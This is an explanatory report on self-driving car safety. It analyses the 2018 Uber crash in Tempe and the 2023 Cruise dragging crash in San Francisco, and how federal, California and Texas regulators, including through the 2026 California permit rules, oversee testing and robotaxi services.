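The car was traveling at 45 mph, or 20.1 meters per second, when it first detected Herzberg, and it slowed a little before hitting her 5.6 seconds later. The NTSB puts the distance it covered in that time at about 107 meters. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, which gives 20.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 meters. If the brakes had taken full effect at once, the car could have continued at full speed for almost four seconds after the first detection and still stopped before reaching Herzberg.

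The software recognized the emergency only about 22 meters before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding when avoiding a collision required harder braking than its limits allowed. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the safety driver time to take over, although the software did not alert her during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

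Uber wanted to avoid false alarms, in which a car brakes violently for a hazard that does not exist. This was reasonable because a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended an Uber car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of those.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have slowed the car much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car only to about 35 mph under that night's limit, or about 23 mph under the looser limit Uber adopted later. The software had already lost far more time during the previous 4.4 seconds, when it failed to predict that Herzberg would enter the car's lane.

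The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Disabling it broke no rule, because federal standards did not require emergency braking.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Slowing the car helped partly by giving her time to get out of the way. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, also restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

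### Why a safety driver stops watching

Uber depended on Vasquez to brake because the Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's own was held back. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Video from inside the car shows that for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, she was looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

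An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. The car was leaving a curve when the radar detected Herzberg, so a driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and about 74 meters before impact. The NTSB calculated that hard braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time.

The dashcam video makes the crash look harder to avoid, because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who went to the site at night found it much brighter than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg when the car was 637 feet from the impact site, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

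People tend to watch an automated system less carefully as they come to trust it, which researchers call automation complacency. Someone steering an ordinary car has to watch the road because the car will soon drift out of its lane otherwise. A safety driver can usually look away without consequence, so each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer. Better software makes the problem worse because people are less likely to catch rare failures. Researchers have also found complacency in air traffic control and aviation. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) said that drivers using partial automation also become disengaged, sometimes for long periods.

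The safety driver began streaming television at 9:16 p.m., before the car had reached a public road, so her mind had not simply wandered. Complacency does not excuse her choice, but it may explain why a trained driver with no disciplinary record thought she could get away with it. Uber required safety drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and could fire them for using a phone. Rules like these need to be backed up, for example by a colleague in the car or a camera that someone checks.

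### One operator and no safety plan

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the safety driver, which let the company run more cars. The driver now had an extra task that sometimes took her eyes off the road, and no colleague beside her who could spot a hazard or object if she used a phone.

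The camera inside the car could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. It therefore knew that some drivers used phones, but it continued to rely on a single driver's attention.

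Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people, but none of them worked on safety full-time. It had no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber had a policy of testing drivers for drugs, but Vasquez never took a test, even after the crash. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but it considered the lack of testing further evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

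Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By the same calculation as above, a car at that speed needs about 9 meters to stop instead of 29. Uber also made several changes to its staffing and software:

- It put a second person back in each car.
- A new camera system sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor.
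- Drivers spend at most four hours per shift behind the wheel, with a break after two.
- The software keeps an object's history when its classification changes, and allows for people crossing away from crosswalks.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even when it can only make a collision less severe.
- The Volvo's own emergency braking stays on, because Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on which system's commands take priority.

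In Uber's simulation of the crash, its software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This is only weak evidence that the new software would avoid other pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. The changes outside the software, a second person in each car and a lower test speed, are easier to judge. Uber had used two people per car before, and it could have lowered its test speed at any time.

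### Who took the blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Uber had breached its duty of care. The family would have had a strong negligence claim because a crash of this kind was foreseeable. Uber had trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers and had caught some drivers using phones.

In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had stepped aside because they had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Maricopa County later considered whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, and in September 2020 she was charged with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, in July 2023.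 The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the court could reclassify her conviction as a misdemeanor.

At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen once it stopped assigning a second employee to each car. The defense also said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. In her NTSB interview, however, she said that she had been using the car's tablet and that the work phone was on the passenger seat. The tablet's records show no such use. If the defense's version were true, her employer's software would have distracted her, but she pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that version.

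Others also thought prosecutors had chosen too narrow a target. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that street-safety advocates wanted Uber, the carmaker and the road's designer held accountable too. The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Visual Expert, a website that analyzes the crash, accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself, because the agency's report describes how badly people supervise automation but still concludes that Vasquez caused the crash.

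The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but the order matters because people remember the "probable cause". Vasquez broke a rule that she knew, and an attentive driver would have had time to act, so she bears real responsibility. But Uber decided how much safety would depend on the driver's attention, and only Uber could change that across its fleet. Replacing her without making that change would have left pedestrians in the same danger.

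The NTSB also criticized Herzberg's conduct. She crossed at night about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, near signs telling pedestrians not to cross, and Arizona law required her to yield to cars. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which the NTSB said may have impaired her perception and judgment. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, acknowledged that some would call this victim-blaming, but wrote that everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety. In a civil trial, her conduct could have reduced the damages.

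Herzberg's illegal crossing does much less to excuse Uber. Arizona law also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian, including one in the wrong place. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Landsberg himself noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 percent away from intersections. A company that tests at night on city streets has to plan for pedestrians who cross as Herzberg did. She took the ordinary risk of traffic by crossing illegally, but she did not agree to take part in a test.

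### Arizona's light requirements

The NTSB listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department as another contributing factor. Under a 2015 executive order, companies could test automated cars without applying to anyone. The order's only requirement for operating the automated system was that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary.

A new order took effect on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, and could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed. The department had no process for checking these statements. Cars with a person inside only had to follow existing laws, so Uber submitted nothing. Arizona in effect treated the safety driver as sufficient protection without asking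 how Uber would keep her attentive.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB published its report in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. Pennsylvania, by contrast, had issued guidance in which the state asked companies how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. For tests above 25 mph, the state called for a second person in the car or enhanced training for a single driver. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving one.

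A similar review in Arizona would probably have raised questions about Uber's use of one driver per car and its unwatched camera footage. It might not have found the flaws in the software, which are much harder to identify from an application. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules made testing safer.

### Recommendations and the federal reply

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States, while the states traditionally regulate drivers. This division does not fit a test car well, because software and a person share control of it. At the time of the crash, NHTSA asked companies to publish safety self-assessments covering 12 subjects, but it did not require or evaluate them. By November 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California.

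The NTSB can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules. In letters dated December 11, 2019, the NTSB (2019) made these recommendations:

- NHTSA should require a self-assessment from every company that tests on public roads. It should then evaluate whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including how it monitors safety drivers.
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the company will manage crashes and inattentive drivers. A group of experts should review it before the state grants a permit.
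- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company.

The National Transportation Safety Board also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to adopt the same kind of review. Uber expected to need until about 2024 to finish its system, but it sold the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora in December 2020.

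In a March 6 letter, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory. It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

Three questions would have revealed several of Uber's weaknesses before the crash: how many people will be in the car, who reviews the video, and whether the company has disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Asking them doesn't require a standard measure of how well a car detects and classifies objects. The NTSB acknowledged that such a measure would be difficult to create, which supports NHTSA's point about the software.

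### Federal rules by late 2026

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It relaxed some of the requirements in 2025. The reports help the agency find dangerous patterns, but they arrive after a crash, and the NTSB wanted a review beforehand.

NHTSA has since planned a rulemaking on the problem it raised in 2020, which would ask the public how to assess automated vehicles and eventually aims to identify driving skills that objective, repeatable tests can measure. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Department of Transportation has also urged developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's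 *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

Other proposals would loosen requirements. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) describes a June proposal to let vehicles designed only to drive themselves be built without brake pedals. A pedal is useless with nobody to press it, but without one the software has to handle every emergency that Uber left to Vasquez. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces that carmakers will have two more years to install automatic emergency braking, the kind of system that Uber had switched off.

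The House also passed a bill on automated vehicles in 2017, but it died in the Senate. The SELF DRIVE Act, a draft before a House subcommittee in January 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For a road test, the developer would have to explain what happens when the safety driver looks away. Reviewing test plans before cars go on the road is still mainly up to the states, and California has required permits since 2014.

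## Cruise, San Francisco and California's staged permits

Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, held the state permits it needed when one of its robotaxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street on October 2, 2023. It had run a driverless service in the city since 2021 and charged for rides since June 2022. Less than eight weeks before the crash, the California Public Utilities Commission had allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge fares at any time of day (*CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023).

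### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman entered a crosswalk on Fifth Street against the signal. She passed in front of the approaching Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. She tumbled over its hood and roof and fell into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The police considered the driver most at fault but also cited the pedestrian.

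The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with officials. Cruise filed both firms' reports with the state and published them, with many of the software details blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

When the woman landed, the robotaxi was about 6.5 meters away and traveling at 18.4 mph. It reached her 0.78 seconds later. Its brakes took effect only in the last quarter of a second, so it was still moving at 18.6 mph when it ran over her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people usually need more than a second to react.

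Before the Nissan hit the woman, the software was tracking both and had predicted a path for each, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent says the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first, but it also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. That would have given the software about two seconds after the first collision to respond.

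### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. It then drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

Cruise had designed this movement as a safety measure. After a collision, the software estimated how severe the impact was and which side of the car was hit, then chose between an emergency stop and pulling over. A car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, so pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side. Here the software had lost track of the woman's position and wrongly registered a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved off to reach a better spot.

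The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. As her body resisted the car, the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a mechanical fault and stopped the car, which came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the collision. In Exponent's view, an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

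No official document separates the injuries caused by the first impact from those caused by the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) states only that the second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. But the dragging is the more serious design failure, because the car only had to stay where it was. Instead it pulled over, relying on the same detection system that had just lost track of a person. A safer rule would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a pedestrian until someone at the scene or watching through the cameras confirmed that nobody was underneath. This would sometimes block a lane for several minutes. About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, according to Newsday.

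### What regulators saw

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, which was described in notes from one preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue." Cruise planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras at its meetings with officials that day and wait for questions. The internet connection failed in several meetings, officials asked no questions, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

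| Agency | Contact on October 3 | Full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call with connection problems; written report omitted the dragging | Received the same day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Video meeting; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Received October 13 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call that omitted the dragging | Received October 19 |
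| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Video played several times without problems; officials asked about the dragging | Shown October 3 |

The city departments, which saw everything that afternoon, had no power over Cruise's permits. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It received the full video after eleven days and suspended Cruise's permits eleven days later. During those three weeks, Cruise could keep running driverless cars that might respond to a collision in the same way.

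Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that employees intended to mislead anyone. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. It could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It also found that a paralegal with little supervision had prepared the crash reports for NHTSA, and that the first to mention the dragging was the report due after 30 days.

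Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of those reports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The prosecutors agreed that technical problems had spoiled the video call, but those problems cannot explain why a written account left out the dragging, or why a second one, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission.

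### Penalties and the end of the service

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said the suspension had no set end date. The DMV's legal grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The fines came later and were small for a company of Cruise's size:

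- The utilities commission fined it $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a ruling from the California Public Utilities Commission asked it to explain why it should not pay the higher sum.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, according to Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.
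- The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

The regulators' fines total about $2.1 million. Fortune reported in May 2024 that Cruise had settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. If that is right, her injury claim cost Cruise several times as much as the fines. Losing the permits hurt the company far more. Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff, most of its senior leaders left, and in December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

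### Two state agencies and a city

The DMV decides whether a company may put an automated car on California's roads and whether the car needs a driver. The utilities commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), the commission checked Cruise and Waymo against its rules for charter carriers in August 2023, including basic safety and insurance requirements, and received a passenger safety plan from each. Those requirements mainly protect people in the car, so pedestrians depend mostly on the DMV for protection.

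The DMV's suspension automatically halted Cruise's passenger service, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). The commission could have kept the service closed even if the DMV had lifted the suspension. The commission's rule on honesty is broader than the criminal charge, since a company can break it by leaving out an essential fact, even if it didn't mean to deceive.

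California cities can comment on driverless permits but do not decide them. An early draft of the driverless testing rules would have made companies coordinate their tests with local authorities, but the California DMV (2018) replaced this with a duty to notify them in writing. San Francisco asked the commission to set safety requirements before it allowed the fleets to expand, and the San Francisco City Attorney (2023) repeated the city's objection to "unlimited expansion" on the day the DMV suspended Cruise. Two months earlier, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had judged that the city was unlikely to win a rehearing. Goedicke and colleagues propose that a public authority's approval stand in for the consent of the people exposed. In this case that authority represented the whole state, although the cars were concentrated in a few cities.

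### The permit stages since April 2026

California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, after three rounds of public comment. A company must still pass through three permit stages, and now needs a set number of test miles to move from one to the next. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main requirements.

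| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Miles needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Yes | 50,000 for light vehicles; 500,000 for heavy ones |
| Driverless testing | No | The same again |
| Deployment | No | None |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per stage. Heavy trucks, which the old rules banned, need a million miles in total, and 200,000 of those must be in California, according to the law firm Covington.

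The California DMV's testing rules define testing to include "demonstrating" a system's capabilities, so a company needs a permit to demonstrate an unfinished car on a public street. It must first have tried the car under controlled conditions that resemble the roads, weather and hours in which it will operate, and must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but the company may not accept payment for the rides.

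A safety driver must have a clean driving record, complete the company's training and be able to take control at once. The sections on safety drivers do not require a second person in the car or a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, the two measures Uber adopted after its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Only those who drive heavy trucks must take drug and alcohol tests. A company could describe better precautions in its application, and officials could press it to do so.

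### What 50,000 miles can prove

California is the only state that requires a specific number of test miles for a permit, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A typical American driver would take about four years to cover that distance.

A company whose cars complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash may still have a crash rate above zero. If injury crashes happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. If we use 5 percent as the cutoff for rates reasonably compatible with a clean record, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ 50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles.

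Human drivers do much better than that. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated in a 2024 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that human-driven cars were in about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo operated.

| Miles without an injury crash | Upper bound per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 | 21 times |
| 100,000 | 30 | 11 times |
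| 500,000 | 6 | 2.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.1 times |

A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have 28 injury crashes per million miles, but would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing a 50,000-mile stage without one. To show with the same confidence that a car is no worse than a human, a company would need about 1.1 million miles with no injury crashes, and more if there were any. Deaths are rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads, so the same calculation gives about 250 million miles. Sidley makes this objection too, quoting research that says a full demonstration could take hundreds of millions or even billions of miles.

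Cruise's own record shows that the requirement would have revealed little. By Cruise's count, the San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile stage has about a 1 percent chance of including a pedestrian injury, and the flaw in the car's response appeared only after a collision. The miles may also cover several versions of the software, and an update can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in the earlier miles.

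Test miles are still useful for finding common problems. A car that brakes hard for shadows or gets stuck in intersections will probably do so many times in 50,000 miles. The new rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue. The mileage requirement can help screen out immature systems, but it doesn't prove that the rest are safe.

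### What a safety case adds

Because so few miles can't establish that a car is safe, the new rules also require the company to describe its safety case in detail at each stage. The description must cover subjects such as software design, cybersecurity, maintenance, remote assistance and the handling of dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified. DMV officials review it and may consult outside experts.

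A reviewer can ask about events too rare to show up in testing. A reviewer could usefully have asked Cruise what its car would do after hitting something it could not locate. Cruise would then have had to explain why pulling over was safe in that situation, or change the design. Engineers could have tested the answer on a closed track with a dummy under the car.

California's rules don't guarantee that anyone will ask how a car decides whether to move again after a crash. They list "post crash vehicle response" among the required subjects, but the details under that heading cover only communication, support for the people involved and data collection. A company also writes its own safety case and may overlook the same scenario that its engineers did. Covington points out that the DMV must be satisfied before deployment that the car poses no "unreasonable risk," but the rules don't define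 the phrase. Catching an omission therefore largely depends on whether the department has reviewers who can find it in a long technical argument.

### Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists

Road tests have also produced the best evidence that driverless cars can protect bystanders. A second study in Traffic Injury Prevention, published by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. It compared the crashes in reports that companies must send to NHTSA with human drivers' crash records, matched to the same cities and similar roads. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists.

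Those are large differences, and the study deserves weight even though Waymo employees wrote it and Waymo supplied the mileage. The companies also write the crash reports, and Cruise falsified one. But that report left out only the dragging and still included the crash, so a study like this one would still have counted it as an injury. The human side of the comparison is less certain, because police never hear of many minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The benchmark also includes drunk and speeding drivers, so a car can beat that average and still do worse than a careful driver.

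The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death in 56.7 million miles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated cars, has repeatedly made this point. The results also don't apply to other companies, including Cruise, which received the same permission from the utilities commission on the same day as Waymo.

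If the benefit is real, it changes the ethical argument for Waymo's present service. Hansson's rule requires the people exposed to benefit, and San Francisco cyclists already do if a Waymo car is less likely to hit them than a human driver is. The benefit was unknown in the early years of testing, as it is for a company starting now.

An average can hide individual crashes, such as one in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near an elementary school during drop-off. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child came into view, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because of the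 school, the crossing guard and the parked cars. Waymo also said that the car stayed still after the collision and pulled over once the child had walked to the sidewalk, a sequence that Cruise's software got wrong.

### Police notices and emergency zones

The 2026 rules also give officials more ways to act after a car has its permit. Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The company must inform the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer indicates that the car endangered others. The DMV can also demand information about risky behavior before a crash occurs. After the Cruise crash, the DMV had to ask for a video that it did not at first know existed. The police had seen the dragging, and a notice from them could have alerted the DMV within a day.

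If the DMV finds a problem, it can now limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. This gives officials an option between doing nothing and stopping a whole service. They may act sooner, since a mistaken limit on driving in rain costs a company much less than a mistaken suspension. Such a limit would not have suited the Cruise crash, because a car that may drag a person is dangerous in any weather.

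Local governments gain one direct power. During a fire, shooting or other emergency, local officials can send companies a message marking an area that their cars must avoid. The company must order its cars out within two minutes of receiving the message, though the cars may take longer to leave. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them a way to move a car by hand.

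If a car has stopped because it hit someone, ordering it to leave is risky because the person may be underneath. The software should not move the car until someone has checked, and the company's safety case should specify which instruction takes priority. Firefighters also need to know whether anyone is underneath before they try to move the car themselves.

The new system may not last in its present form. The California Teamsters, a union, have threatened to challenge the rules in court. The SELF DRIVE Act, the federal bill that would require safety cases, would also bar states from restricting automated cars whose makers have a safety case, according to Sidley. How much authority California would keep is unclear, but it might still collect police notices about a dangerous car and no longer have the power to keep that car off the road.

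## Robotaxi pilots in Austin and London

A public pilot is a limited service or trial among the general public, meant to show whether a system is ready for wider use. Austin and London both have robotaxi pilots, but their laws assign the burden of proof differently. In Texas, a company declares that its cars meet the state's requirements, and the state must then let it operate. In Britain, a company that wants to remove the driver has to convince two national agencies, and in London the city's transport authority can also refuse permission. By the fall of 2026, Austin had robotaxis without steering wheels, while London's still had drivers.

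### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla opened its Austin service to invited riders in June 2025. It had about a dozen Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). These employees, called safety monitors, sat on the passenger side, where they could stop the car with a touchscreen button and perhaps grab the steering wheel, but could not reach the brake pedal.

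Uber's safety driver in Tempe had more control than a monitor with a stop button. A car moving at 30 mph covers about 13 meters per second, so if a monitor takes a second and a half to notice a hazard and press the button, the car travels 20 meters before it starts to brake. A monitor can deal with a car that gets stuck or misinterprets a situation, but is little help to someone who steps off the curb in front of it.

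Tesla removed the monitors in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Waymo’s Texas Robotaxi Fleet Vastly Outnumbers Tesla’s, DMV Records Show*. The company also has remote operators who can intervene. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that in July Tesla filed four more crash reports with the federal regulator, NHTSA, and that one was classed as a remote-operator collision. A remote operator depends on cameras and a network connection, and cannot get out to check whether somebody is under the car.

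*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in a later batch of reports. It argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself within set conditions and needs nobody to take over. Remote help does not disprove the claim, because a Level 4 car may stop safely and then wait for advice, but the claim would be false if the cars regularly needed a person to prevent a crash.

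In early September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

### What the crash reports leave out

Parameter, a news site, counted 17 federal crash reports involving Tesla's Austin robotaxis from July 2025 through April 2026. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relayed a count of eight Cybercab crashes in about two months.

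In the service's first months, Tesla had NHTSA withhold the narrative in each crash report, the paragraph explaining how the crash happened, as confidential business information. Readers could see the place, the month and the severity of any injury, but usually could not tell whether the robotaxi was at fault. Waymo left its narratives readable. A report without a narrative falls far short of the data sharing that Goedicke and colleagues propose.

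At least one later Tesla crash narrative is public. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders said they had sought medical care. The entry, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, lists a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury. Crash totals need careful interpretation because this incident counts as one crash, just as a collision with a cyclist would.

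A crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. Tesla told investors in October 2025 that its Austin cars had covered about 250,000 miles, but the 17 reports cover a period that ended six months later. The cars would have had one reported crash per 29,000 miles if the total had reached 500,000 miles by April, or one per 59,000 if it had reached a million.

Chance adds more uncertainty, since a count of 17 is compatible with an underlying average of about 10 to 27. Comparing either rate with that of human drivers is harder still, because people rarely report hitting potholes or scraping bumpers. Motorhead's analysis found that robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven. If that is right, it is a warning sign, but the cause could be worse software, harder streets or the loss of the monitors.

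### Texas law before and after Senate Bill 2807

No Texas official had to approve Tesla's service when it launched. Under the state law then in force, an automated car had to have a recording device, be registered and insured, be able to obey traffic laws, and meet federal standards. Cities and state agencies could not add requirements.

Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, created a state authorization for companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but the requirement became enforceable only on May 28, 2026, ninety days after the last of the detailed rules. To get an authorization, the company or the manufacturer must state in writing that each vehicle:

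- can obey Texas traffic laws;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including safety standards;
- can bring itself to a stable stop if the driving system fails;
- is registered and titled in Texas;
- has the required insurance.

The company must also give the state police agency, the Department of Public Safety, a plan for emergency crews that covers how to recognize, move and tow the car and how to contact support staff.

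The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) checks that the application is complete. If it is, the department "shall approve" it under the law. Officials do not test the car or review a safety case. Nor do they require a minimum number of test miles, as California does at each of its permit stages. The authorization costs nothing and does not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Operating without one is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

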